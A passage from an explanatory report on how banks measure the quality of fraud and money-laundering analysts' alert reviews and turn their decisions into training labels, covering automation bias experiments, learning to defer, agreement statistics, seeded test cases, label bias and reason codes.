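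When most alerts are false, ranking analysts by accuracy can favor one who reads nothing over one who reviews carefully. At the earlier example's precision of 7.4%, an analyst who reviews 240 alerts a month will see about 18 cases of fraud and 222 false positives. An analyst who closed all 240 unread would be right 92.5% of the time, while a careful one who caught 14 of the 18 frauds but escalated 22 innocent customers would be right only 89% of the time.

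Escalating too much is the opposite failure. An analyst who fears blame may escalate even alerts that the file explains. Suppose a team handles 4,800 alerts a month and its escalation rate rises from 15% to 30%. If each case takes three hours at the second level, the extra 720 cases would require 18 more analysts. Without them, serious cases would wait behind trivial ones.

Analysts can also disagree in good faith. One might accept the furniture wholesaler's invoice while a colleague insists on seeing the contract, so the outcome for the customer depends on which of them reviews the alert.

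### Experiments with professional fraud analysts

Two linked experiments tested real fraud analysts on real payments. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether analysts made better decisions when they were shown a model's score, and then an explanation of the score. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai. Three professional analysts reviewed purchases from an online retailer, all with mid-range scores, where the model was unsure.

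The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, as calculated by one of three methods (SHAP, TreeInterpreter or LIME). The analysts reviewed 200 transactions in each of the first two stages and 300 with each explanation method. Half the transactions were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

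In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts in a setting closer to their normal work. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate a transaction, and used 500 transactions for each condition. They also added two sets of fake explanations, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant features such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp.

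| Analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: time | 2022: accuracy | 2022: time | 2022: fraud caught | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 79 s | 49% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 51 s | 49% | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 60% | 46 s | 82% | 67 s | 38% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 s | 81% | 66 s | 41% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 59% | 50 s | 83% | 58 s | 39% | 11.6% |
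| With random features | – | – | 83% | 56 s | 39% | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81% | 62 s | 30% | 9.7% |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster but lowered their accuracy to about chance. Explanations seemed to recover much of the loss, though the improvement was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and real explanations did no better than fake ones.

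The last column shows what wrong decisions cost the retailer, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value and that rejecting a good one costs 0.8 times its value, allowing for lost future business. They estimated the revenue from perfect decisions as four times the value of all good purchases.

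This measure matters because an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time, better than any result in the table. But if fraudulent and good purchases were of similar size, approving everything would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, compared with 9–12% for the analysts, so they were worth having despite their lower accuracy.

The second experiment is the better guide, because analysts who normally see 15% fraud may judge badly when half the queue is fraudulent. But both experiments introduced the score and the explanations in a fixed order, so some of the gain in speed may have come from practice. Each condition also had only about 75 frauds, so the drop in fraud caught, from 49% to around 40% with explanations, amounts to seven or eight transactions. That drop could be due to chance, but it could also mean that explanations do harm.

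The analysts felt better informed with LIME and were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone, but their decisions were no better. A bank will therefore learn little about whether a new tool works by asking its analysts whether they like it.

These results come from card-payment reviews that took about a minute, so they may not apply to laundering cases. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A list of feature weights gives the analyst little to check, so a summary that links each statement to a contract or a register entry might reduce over-reliance more.

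### Do AI-written case summaries help?

Evidence on written summaries is newer and more limited. For *Co-Investigator AI*, six experienced investigators at a financial technology company scored drafts of suspicious activity reports at 70% for completeness and estimated the time saved at 61%. These ratings suggest the drafts were a useful start, but nobody tested whether investigators made better decisions with them or noticed what was missing.

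A controlled experiment in a neighbouring field had more encouraging results. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes a tool that looks for companies exaggerating their use of AI. Fourteen analysts at two provincial securities regulators used either their standard tools alone or those tools plus evidence reports from the new one. Those with the reports had a detection rate 28.3 percentage points higher and finished 43.1% faster, with no significant difference in false positives. The analysts particularly valued evidence for individual claims rather than a verdict on a whole document. But the group was small, and exaggerated claims in company documents are probably easier to check than the purpose of a payment.

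Many evaluations leave out the analyst. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) reviews one system that investigated 500 card-fraud cases. The system's developers measured how well it recovered evidence and how consistent its logic was. The review recommends also testing whether summaries help analysts and whether they cause automation bias.

A bank should include the time people spend checking the AI's work in any trial. Hall gives American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. An analyst who skips that verification will appear much more productive than one who does it.

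### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

If the model is better at some cases and analysts at others, the bank can try to divide the work accordingly. The simplest method, rejection learning, lets the model decide the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to people. Another method, learning to defer, also estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about a case, and sends it to the model or to the best analyst for that case.

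Workload limits complicate this, because the best analyst cannot take every case. Suppose two analysts have time for one case each:

| | Trade case | Cash case |
|---|---|---|
| Senior analyst's chance of being right | 95% | 90% |
| Junior analyst's chance of being right | 90% | 60% |

The senior analyst is better at both trade and cash cases. If the trade case comes up first and goes to the senior analyst, the junior analyst gets the cash case, and the bank can expect 1.55 correct decisions out of two. If the bank looks at both cases before assigning them, it can give the cash case to the senior analyst and the trade case to the junior analyst, and expect 1.8 correct decisions.

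Testing such methods requires many decisions by many analysts on cases with known answers, and banks don't publish those. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) therefore simulates a team of 50 fraud analysts. It starts with synthetic bank-account applications labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, and generates each analyst's decisions by randomly flipping some of the correct answers. The probability of a flip depends on the application and, for many analysts, on the model's score. Some simulated analysts rely heavily on the score, and some are biased against older applicants.

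In the test with a mixed team of analysts, the model alone had a weighted error total of 918, counting each missed fraud as 1 and each wrongly rejected customer as about 0.05. Automatically rejecting the riskiest 5% of cases and giving the next riskiest to analysts at random reduced the total to between 746 and 768. Assigning those cases based on predictions of each analyst's errors did slightly worse, at 765 to 790. The researchers suggest that the training data held too few frauds to predict the analysts' errors well.

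The simulation also shows why automation bias matters. With random assignment, a team of analysts who relied heavily on the score reduced the cost only to about 815, while a standard team reduced it to about 740. Individual analysts in the two teams were about equally accurate, but those in the first tended to repeat the model's mistakes. The size of the gap depends on how the researchers programmed the analysts, but the same problem could easily occur at a bank.

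A follow-up, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), had more success with assignment. It used one model to predict fraud and another to predict whether each of nine simulated analysts would be right. A solver then assigned a whole batch of alerts at once, within each analyst's workload limit. In one typical scenario, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 if the model decided alone, 4.0 with random assignment and 3.4 with the new method. The average reduction across the tests was 8.4%. In one of the six scenarios, the method was not clearly better than random assignment.

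Real analysts' performance also varies. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy that falls with fatigue, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with performance that shifts over time. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on instant payments, where an alert is lost if nobody reviews it before the hold expires.

To use any of this, a bank would need records of its own analysts' decisions, as the FiFAR paper stresses. It would also need to know which decisions were correct. Fraud teams often find out when a customer disputes a payment. In money-laundering cases, "correct" may mean only that a second analyst agreed, so the system would learn to send cases to whoever agrees with colleagues most often.

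How cases are assigned can also make performance figures unfair. If the strongest analyst gets all the hardest cases, their error rate may be higher than everyone else's. Alves, Leitão and colleagues propose giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging them on those. The same precaution makes sense at any bank where managers give difficult alerts to their best analysts.

### Blind second review

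In a blind second review, another analyst judges the same alert without seeing the first decision or the model's recommendation. The sample should be random, since a supervisor who picks odd-looking files will learn little about ordinary ones. It also has to be recent, because staff and criminals change. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) argues that old outcomes and current scores cannot by themselves guarantee that automated decisions are still safe, and calls for fresh random audits. Human decisions need the same check.

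A team with 4,800 alerts a month could review 240 of them (5%) a second time. At 30 minutes each, this would take 120 hours, or one full-time analyst. The sample would contain only about 18 alerts worth investigating. If the team catches 80% of those, the second review would find three or four misses, so the bank would need to combine several months of results before drawing conclusions.

Having a second analyst review the same case measures how consistent the reviewers are, but not whether they are right. Two analysts with the same training may accept the same forged invoice. A senior colleague with more time can settle disagreements, but the colleague's decision is still an opinion, and nobody would look again at the cases where both analysts made the same mistake.

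### Agreement corrected for chance

Since analysts close most alerts, they will agree often even if neither reads anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of alerts on which two analysts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them escalates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two analysts review the same 200 alerts:

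| | Second analyst closes | Second analyst escalates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst closes | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| First analyst escalates | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Suppose two analysts review the same 200 alerts, and each closes 90% and escalates 10%. They agree on 180 alerts, or 90%. By chance alone, they would both close 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both escalate 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82%. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Despite the 90% agreement, each analyst closed half of the alerts that the other escalated.

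Kappa is unreliable when escalations are rare. If the two analysts had agreed on 13 escalations instead of 10, with the same totals, kappa would have risen to 0.61. In *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026), two people labelled 228 fraud reports and reached an average kappa of 0.68, which counts as substantial on a common scale. The two lowest values, 0.48 and 0.49, were for questions with fewer than 30 positive cases.

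Two reviewers can agree often and still do little better than chance. In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students checked the same 198 pieces of AI output on financial reports. One judged 79% fully correct and the other 92%, and the researchers settled on an accuracy of 73%. If that figure counts the items both students passed, they agreed 75% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.03. A bank that has staff check AI drafts could easily get the same result if it doesn't define what counts as an error.

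A high kappa doesn't prove good work either, because two analysts who always follow the model will agree perfectly. A sudden change in agreement is more informative. In the first retailer experiment, agreement among the three analysts fell from 77% to 63% when they saw the score, and a version of kappa for larger groups fell from 0.41 to −0.02. Only about 25 transactions in each stage went to all three, so Jesus and colleagues caution that the sample was probably too small.

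### Known cases hidden in the queue

Seeding means putting cases with known answers into the normal queue without telling the analysts. The bank can take old cases that ended in a conviction or a confirmed fraud, change the names and dates, and mix in well-documented innocent ones. A good pair would be a genuine merger and the same merger with a false consultancy invoice added. The bank has to remove the seeded cases before an analyst contacts a customer or files a report.

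This is the only test here that measures recall directly, but it needs a reasonable number of cases. If a team catches 34 of 40 planted guilty cases, its recall on such cases is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 93%. One miss in five cases is almost no evidence about an individual analyst's recall, so managers should not use it in a pay review.

Seeding can also measure automation bias. The bank gives some analysts a correct AI summary of a seeded case and others a summary that omits the key payment. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second miss the payment, the faulty summary raised the miss rate by about 30 percentage points. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends inserting errors into AI output, tracking who notices them, and sharing the results anonymously with the team.

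If many analysts follow the faulty summary, the bank can ask them to write down a provisional decision before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. This step takes up some of the time the summary was meant to save, so a bank might use it only for complex cases.

Seeded cases show how well analysts recognise crimes the bank already understands, but not how many new schemes get through. Analysts may also spot a recycled case, and too many seeded cases would change what they expect to find, as the 50% fraud rate may have done in the retailer experiment.

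### Overturn rates and time per alert

An overturn rate is the share of decisions that a later reviewer changes. The bank should calculate it separately for closures and escalations, because an analyst who escalates everything will never have a closure overturned. A low rate may mean that the analysts are doing good work, or that the later reviewers are also approving decisions without examining them properly.

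A bank can better interpret how often analysts overturn the model's recommendations if it has an independent estimate of how often the model is wrong. Suppose blind review suggests that 40 in every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If analysts overturn only five in every 1,000, then 35 wrong recommendations still stand, even if all five reversals are justified.

Comparing the time spent on each alert with the log of opened files can reveal reviews that cannot have happened. Review times that shrink towards the end of a shift may be a sign of fatigue. But a fast review isn't necessarily a careless one. In the second retailer experiment, the score saved analysts 28 seconds per transaction with no measurable loss of revenue. If managers make time a target, analysts will meet it, and review times will become a poor measure of the quality of their work.

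The measures are more useful in combination:

| Likely problem | Seeded cases | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the model's view | Analysts miss more when the AI summary is wrong | They overturn far fewer recommendations than the model gets wrong |
| Closing by habit | Analysts miss guilty cases with or without a summary | Very short reviews and unopened documents |
| Escalating to be safe | Analysts catch guilty cases but escalate innocent ones too | The second level quickly closes most of what it receives |
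| Inconsistent standards | Different analysts miss different cases | Low kappa in blind review |

Occasionally a bank finds out later whether its reviewers were right, when police ask about a customer or a court convicts one. The bank should then look up every earlier alert on that customer and find out who closed it, what they had seen and how long they took. These cases are few and include only criminals who were caught, but they are worth the effort because they give the bank an answer that did not come from its own staff.

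## Turning analysts' decisions into training data

Each alert that an analyst closes or escalates can be used to train a supervised model, which learns to predict the recorded outcome, or label, for new alerts. In *Teaching Machines to Spot What Matters*, Lee (2025), a compliance consultant, says that banks mostly discard their data on false positives, apart from manual tuning exercises every one to two years. This is Lee's opinion rather than a survey finding. Keeping the data would not be enough, however, because the label records the bank's decision, which may have been wrong about the customer.

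### What a label records

Banks can train on several outcomes, and none of them is the truth.

| Label | What it shows | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst escalated the alert | The first review found no good explanation | The explanation may turn up the next day |
| The bank filed a SAR | Suspicion remained after an investigation | A SAR doesn't prove a crime, and some banks file more readily than others |
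| The bank closed the account | The bank no longer wanted the customer | The reason may have been cost, not crime |
| The customer confirmed fraud | The account holder denies making the payment | Some claims are false, and few launderers report themselves |

Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) write in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* that a bank rarely finds out whether a laundering suspect was guilty, so they trained a model to predict which transactions the Norwegian bank DNB would report. That is a sensible target, since reporting suspicion is the bank's job. But a score of 0.9 from such a model means that DNB's investigators would probably file a report, not that the customer is probably a launderer. Even when a report leads to a conviction, the bank seldom hears promptly. *AMLgentex* (2025) adds that criminals may have changed their methods by then.

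Developers also have to decide what the label applies to. A bank may report the same customer several times and find nothing wrong in between, so a single label for the account would contradict some of the bank's decisions. Jullum and colleagues avoided this by labelling transactions instead. Eddin and colleagues started with labelled transfers but marked both accounts in a suspicious transfer as suspicious on the day of the transfer. If a SAR covered the furniture wholesaler's payment to the factory, this method would label the factory suspicious too.

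A yes-or-no label also loses information. Torres and colleagues allow three outcomes for an alert, and one of them, continued monitoring, fits neither "suspicious" nor "legitimate", so developers who give such an alert either label are guessing.

### Only flagged activity gets a label

In the earlier example, analysts review 10,790 flagged customer-months, and nobody reviews the other 989,210, which include 200 suspicious ones. If developers label everything unflagged as legitimate, they train the model to treat those 200 as harmless.

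*Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) takes a more careful approach. It treats a confirmed fraud as reliable and everything else as unknown. If *p* is the true chance of fraud and η is the share of frauds that nobody confirms, then

chance of a recorded fraud = (1 − η)*p*.

If a bank misses 40% of all suspicious activity, customers with a true risk of 10% appear to have a risk of 6%, and those with a true risk of 5% appear to have a risk of 3%. These figures are too low, but the order is right, so analysts would still start with the right alerts.

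The labels distort relative risk when the bank misses some crimes more often than others. If it catches 80% of cash structuring but 10% of trade-based laundering, two groups with a true risk of 10%, one for each crime, appear to have risks of 8% and 1%. A model trained on these labels learns that trade-based laundering is very rare. The paper's method assumes that η is the same for every case, which is unlikely at a bank whose rules determine what analysts see. A SAR is also weaker evidence than a confirmed fraud.

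Collecting more labels in the same way may never correct the error. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) study insurers, who can observe fraud only in the claims they investigate. They warn that this can make learning inconsistent, meaning the model may not get closer to the truth as claims accumulate. If a bank's model scores trade customers too low, nobody reviews them, so the bank gets no labels that could correct the score.

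Reviewing some activity at random would break this circle, but at the rates in the example, analysts would have to review about 4,900 unflagged customer-months to find one suspicious one, which would take about 2,500 hours. Sampling the alerts that a triage model has closed would take about 50 hours for each suspicious alert found.

The Dutch Banking Association warns that staff often review sampled cases by a quicker process, without contacting the customer. A "not suspicious" label from that process is weaker evidence than one from a full investigation, so the bank should record which process produced each label.

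### Confirmed outcomes arrive late

Reliable fraud labels take weeks to months to arrive, according to *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026). *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) notes that the delay can be 12 to 36 months in consumer credit, because the lender has to wait for the loan to end. A bank may never get confirmation of suspected money laundering.

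An alert that will lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR) can look the same in the training data as a false alarm until the report is filed. Suppose a bank usually takes two months to get from an alert to a SAR, and it retrains its model at the end of December. Hardly any alerts from November and December will have led to a SAR by then. If developers label the rest legitimate and a new scheme began in November, the model learns to treat that scheme as legitimate.

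An analyst's label on an alert can also become wrong over time. Some of the OCBC accounts that Zhang and colleagues describe turned bad within weeks, so a "false positive" label from the first week could be wrong by the second month.

The simplest remedy is to leave out alerts that are too recent to have a reliable outcome, but then the training data omits the newest behaviour. Eddin and colleagues tried filling the gap with pseudo-labels, which are a model's guesses at the missing outcomes. They used a first model to score recent transfers and treated those scoring above 0.25 as suspicious. They then measured how closely each account was linked to known or presumed suspicious accounts. If the true outcomes had been available immediately, using these links would have raised by 13.4 percentage points the share of suspicious alerts caught, compared with a model that used only each account's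 own history. With a week's delay and pseudo-labels, the gain was 6.4 points. Some benefit remained even with a month's delay, but pseudo-labels can't reveal a scheme that the first model misses.

### Models learn analysts' mistakes

A supervised model copies the decisions in its training data, including the bad ones. The bank that reported customers for visiting several branches, when each branch had limited their withdrawals, would have taught a model that such visits are suspicious. Even if a teller told an analyst about the limits, the model would still learn this unless someone corrected the label.

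A model trained on analysts' decisions can perpetuate their biases. Suppose two groups of customers each trigger 1,000 alerts, 50 of which are truly suspicious. Analysts correctly report 40 in each group, but because they distrust payments from one country, they also wrongly report 30 customers in the second group. The model learns a risk of 4% for the first group and 7% for the second. If the bank automatically closes alerts below 5%, it stops reviewing the first group. All future reports then come from the second group, which seems to confirm that it is riskier. The Dutch Banking Association warns of such feedback loops and suggests comparing false-positive rates between groups. Here that comparison would mislead, because the 30 innocent customers count as correct alerts. To trust it, the bank first needs an independent review of a sample.

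A model can also use past decisions as inputs. Jullum and colleagues included the share of each party's earlier transactions that had led to an alert, a case or a report. These inputs are useful, but one mistaken report can then raise a customer's score for a long time.

Testing a model against the same kind of labels won't expose these mistakes. *Argo-Bench* (2026) includes a simulated task in which an AI agent has to find couriers who steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained several models using the company's earlier decisions about couriers as labels, and reached an AUC of 0.932 on later data. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) But the earlier decisions were reliable in one direction only, so the high AUC mainly shows that Astra could predict those decisions. Astra did not choose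 the labels unprompted, since the task's instructions had recommended them, and its own note called them proxies. A bank's developers could easily be told to use analysts' decisions in the same way.

### Which examples to train on

Developers usually use new labels by retraining the model periodically. They collect recent outcomes, train a new version and compare it with the old one. The Dutch Banking Association advises doing this about once a year, even if the model seems to be working well. It says fully automated retraining is rarely practical, because labels arrive late and an automatic update might lose coverage of a particular risk. It also advises keeping all of a customer's records together in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the model can score well in the test by recognising customers from the training data.

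Jullum and colleagues tested which past transactions belong in the training data. From April 2014 to June 2016, they had 603 transactions that DNB had reported, 13,782 that had raised an alert without leading to a report, and 13,782 ordinary ones that nobody had investigated. They trained models on equally large sets containing different mixtures of these transactions, then tested the models on transactions from the following six months.

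| Training data | AUC, all transactions | AUC, alerts only | Share to review to find 95% of reported transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | 0.907 | 0.822 | 31.5% |
| Without unreported alerts | 0.852 | 0.706 | 37.3% |
| Without ordinary transactions | 0.872 | 0.819 | 45.2% |

A model trained without the unreported alerts has no examples of alerts that turned out to be innocent. It can do well in training just by telling alerts from ordinary payments, which doesn't help an analyst who reviews only alerts. In the test, it gave far too high a probability to alerts that DNB had not reported. A bank that keeps its SARs but throws away its false positives would end up with a model like this.

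Ordinary transactions made almost no difference to how well the model ranked alerts, so a triage model may not need them, though they matter for a model that scores all activity. With the model trained on all three types, finding 95% of the reported transactions took 36% fewer reviews than with DNB's existing process. However, the existing process had already caught those transactions, so the test could not show whether the model would find others.

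The researchers also tried giving the model separate labels for alerts that DNB cleared at first review and alerts that it cleared after an investigation. The AUC rose only from 0.907 to 0.910, well within the margin of error, so more detailed labels don't automatically help. However, these labels only recorded how far an alert had got and didn't include DNB's reason for clearing it.

*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) applies similar methods to laundering through insurance claims, and adds labels from related crimes. A model trained only on laundering labels did worst. Adding labels from fraud cases and fraud investigations improved the results, probably because the crimes share features. A bank could also add fraud labels, many of which victims have confirmed. The model would then predict a mixture of crimes, so the bank would still have to test it on laundering alone. Even that test would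 be imperfect because it would rely on laundering labels, which in the insurance study came from limited internal investigations without systematic feedback from the authorities.

### Keeping fast feedback separate from slow labels

Card-fraud teams get some training labels quickly and others slowly. An investigator who phones a cardholder about an alert often learns straight away whether the payment was genuine. For all other payments, the bank waits for customers to dispute them and, after perhaps a month, counts the undisputed ones as genuine. The investigators' labels are therefore more current, but they cover only the few payments that looked risky.

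In 2017, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, proposed training one model on each set of labels and averaging their scores:

*P* = α*P*_fast + (1 − α)*P*_slow

Here α is the weight on the fast-label model. With equal weights, a payment that scores 0.9 on one model and 0.5 on the other gets 0.7.

They tested this on over 75 million online card payments, assuming that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that slow labels took a week. The averaged score produced more precise alerts than a single model trained on all the labels, in which the slow labels heavily outnumbered the fast ones. The fast-label model also beat that single model at picking the riskiest payments, but was poor at ranking payments overall. Using equal weights in the average worked about as well as choosing the best weight each day in hindsight.

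Fast labels also helped when behaviour changed suddenly. The researchers simulated such a change by joining data from two non-consecutive months. The share of checked cards that turned out to be fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the averaged score and by 12.5% with the slow-label model alone.

The researchers then tried to correct the bias in the fast labels by giving more weight to payments that the detector had been unlikely to select. This made the alerts less precise, because the detector selects payments that look fraudulent and the correction reduced the influence of the most likely frauds. The same correction worked when they instead picked payments at random from those over €500. A bank therefore can't rely on reweighting to correct the bias in labels that come only from its own alerts.

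These are older results from card fraud, and the method may help less with money laundering. A bank could treat first-review decisions as fast labels and the results of full investigations as slow ones, but both would come from its own staff. In card fraud, some of the slow labels come from customers, who can report fraud the bank missed.

### Choosing cases for what they teach

In active learning, the model selects some cases for review because their labels would improve it most. These are often the cases it scores near 50%, since either answer from the analyst would change the model. The label on an alert that scores 99% usually only confirms what the model already predicts.

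Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought investigators would ignore requests to review transactions for the model's benefit. Investigators' job is to catch fraud, and each such review takes the place of a riskier case. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless built on the group's two-model system and used active learning to supply the fast labels. There is less evidence on active learning for detecting money laundering. Jullum and colleagues mention a 2009 study that had data on only 92 accounts from a financial institution.

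Reviewing cases chosen to teach the model something can mean finding fewer suspicious ones, but the bank can keep this loss manageable by limiting the number of learning cases. Suppose a team reviews 4,800 alerts a month and uses 240 of those reviews for learning cases instead of the lowest-ranked alerts it would otherwise review. If 3% of the displaced alerts and 1% of the learning cases are suspicious, the team finds about five fewer suspicious cases a month. That may be worth accepting if the labels improve the model for the next year.

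Some of the 240 cases should be chosen at random. A model may give a very low fraud score to a scheme that was absent from its training data, so choosing only cases with borderline scores would miss that scheme.

### Adjusting an anomaly detector after each review

An anomaly detector can start without labels and still learn from analysts' decisions. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017) adapts the isolation forest to learn from this feedback. An isolation forest scores customers by how few random cuts separate them from everyone else. Analysts keep reviewing the top-ranked case, so training the model doesn't take them away from risky alerts.

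Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization*, use a simpler update. Each branch of a tree starts with a weight of 1, and a customer's score is minus the sum of the weights on the path to that customer. A short path therefore gives a high score. After each review, the algorithm changes every weight on the reviewed customer's path:

new weight = old weight − *y*

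Here *y* is 1 if the analyst found something suspicious and −1 if not, and no weight can fall below 0. The weights on the path rise from 1 to 2 after a harmless result and fall to 0 after a suspicious one.

Suppose a tree isolates customer A after three branches, B after four and C after five. A and B share their first two branches, while C shares none with either.

| Customer | Score before the review | If A is harmless | If A is suspicious |
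|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −6 | 0 |
| B | −4 | −6 | −2 |
| C | −5 | −5 | −5 |

A has the highest score, so the analyst reviews A first. If the analyst finds A harmless, B's score falls too, and C is next. If the analyst finds A suspicious, B's score rises and B is next. A real forest makes the same change in every tree.

This works well if A and B are alike in the ways that matter. But suppose A is the packaging company in the middle of its merger, and B is a company passing on stolen money. If both stand out because a large sum arrived and left within a day, clearing A also pushes B down the queue. The detector can't learn that A was cleared because of the merger, since none of its inputs record it.

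Das and colleagues tested their version on eight public datasets. Feedback never made the results worse, and it sometimes doubled the number of real anomalies found in the same number of reviews. Siddiqui and colleagues also found large gains on most of their tests, though on one group of datasets the update shown here did slightly worse than no feedback. Neither team used bank data, and their simulated analysts always gave the right answer. Real analysts make mistakes, and under this method one wrong closure immediately lowers the scores of similar customers.

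### What 200 alerts can teach about mergers

Suppose a bank retrains its triage model on 200 alerts for large sums that arrived and quickly left. Analysts traced 60 of them to verified corporate events.

| | Alerts | Reported | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified corporate event | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| No verified event | 140 | 10 | 7.1% |
| All | 200 | 10 | 5% |

If the alerts are otherwise alike, a model without an event field can learn only the average risk, 5% for all 200. A model with an event field can learn that the risk is about 0% for the 60 alerts on merging companies and 7.1% for the other 140.

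If the bank automatically closes alerts scored below 6%, the model without the field closes all 200, including the ten that should have been reported. The model with the field closes 60 and sends the other 140 to analysts, who can then find all ten.

However, 60 alerts are too few to show that the risk is zero. If 5% of event alerts deserved a report, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 60. A simple correction adds one imaginary reported alert and one unreported alert to the 60, which gives an estimate of 1/62, or 1.6%. This estimate is safer than zero until the bank has more cases.

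The field also has to record only what the bank knew when the alert fired. If analysts fill it in while closing alerts, it will be nearly perfect in the training data and blank on every new alert. Developers should store its value at the time of the alert and distinguish "no event found" from "not checked yet". Suppose the bank had verified only 20 of the 60 events before the alerts fired. The model could then separate those 20 alerts, but it would give the other 180 the same risk, 10/180 or 5.6%. To get the full benefit, the bank would have to score alerts again once someone had verified the event.

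### Why "false positive" is not enough

A bank that recorded only "false positive" would give 190 of the 200 alerts the same label. Some companies had merged, some had an ordinary large order, and some had errors in their records. In other cases the analyst may have found neither an explanation nor enough evidence for a report. A model trained on that label could learn to treat large, fast payments as generally low risk, although a merger explains only certain payments during a certain period.

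Reason codes keep these cases apart. Lee suggests that reviewers who reject a model's output should choose a reason from a fixed list, and the same approach suits alert closures. A short list might look like this:

| Reason code | When to use it | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Verified corporate event | Independent evidence confirms the event, and the payments match it | Label the matched payments legitimate, and record the event and its dates |
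| Ordinary business | Documents explain the payments without any special event | Label the payments legitimate |
| Data error | A wrong record caused the alert | Correct the record and leave the alert out |
| Duplicate | Another alert covers the same activity | Keep only one of them |
| Unexplained, not reported | The analyst found neither an explanation nor enough grounds for a SAR | Do not label it legitimate |
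| Under monitoring | The outcome depends on what happens next | Wait until the review date |
| Reported | The bank filed a SAR | Label it suspicious, and record the type of crime |

"Unexplained, not reported" is probably the code that banks will most want to leave out, because it records that an analyst closed an alert without understanding it. Without this code, analysts have to call such alerts legitimate, and the model learns to close similar ones. If the code is available, developers can exclude these alerts from training or treat them as unknown, but excluding them leaves examples that are easier than the alerts the model will face.

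Removing duplicates matters because ten alerts about one company would otherwise count as ten separate training examples. For a similar reason, Jullum and colleagues kept only one alerted transaction per case.

The list of codes has to be short enough that analysts use it properly. With 60 codes in a menu, many will pick the first that roughly fits. An "other" option with a text box helps, and if analysts keep typing the same explanation, the bank can add a code for it. The second reviewers who check decisions should check the codes too.

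### Who can set the event field

If customers can set the event field themselves, launderers will use it. The most obvious weakness would be an online form with a box marked "our company is merging". Less obviously, a relationship manager might fill in the field after a phone call from the customer, or software might set it whenever a payment reference contains the word "acquisition".

Suppose the ten companies that deserved reports all learn to claim a merger. The bank then has 70 alerts marked as corporate events, of which 10 (14%) are suspicious. The model still gives them a risk of about 0%, so the bank closes them without review and files no reports. At the next retraining, the data show 70 event alerts and no SARs, which reinforces the model's low risk estimate instead of correcting it.

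Only an employee who is not involved in the customer relationship should be able to mark a merger as verified, and the mark should be as narrow as the expected-activity note for the packaging company. Developers can include a customer's unverified claim as a separate input so that the model can learn how reliable such claims are.

The bank should also send a random share of event alerts to analysts, whatever their score. If analysts reviewed seven of the 70, they would have about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one of the ten false claims. A single confirmed case would lead the bank to check the other 63.

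## Tuning rules and thresholds, and testing the change

Banks also use analysts' decisions to tune, or adjust, their rules and thresholds. Analysts and customers complain when a threshold is too low and fills the queue with false positives, but usually nobody notices when one is too high and lets crime through. A bank that tunes only in response to complaints will therefore keep raising its thresholds, so banks have to test what each change would miss.

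### From closed alerts to a proposed change

Tuning starts with grouping closed alerts by rule and reason code. For example, the 200 alerts for large sums that arrived and quickly left might all have come from one rule with a threshold of €100,000.

| Outcome | Alerts | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Verified corporate event | 60 | A narrow exception |
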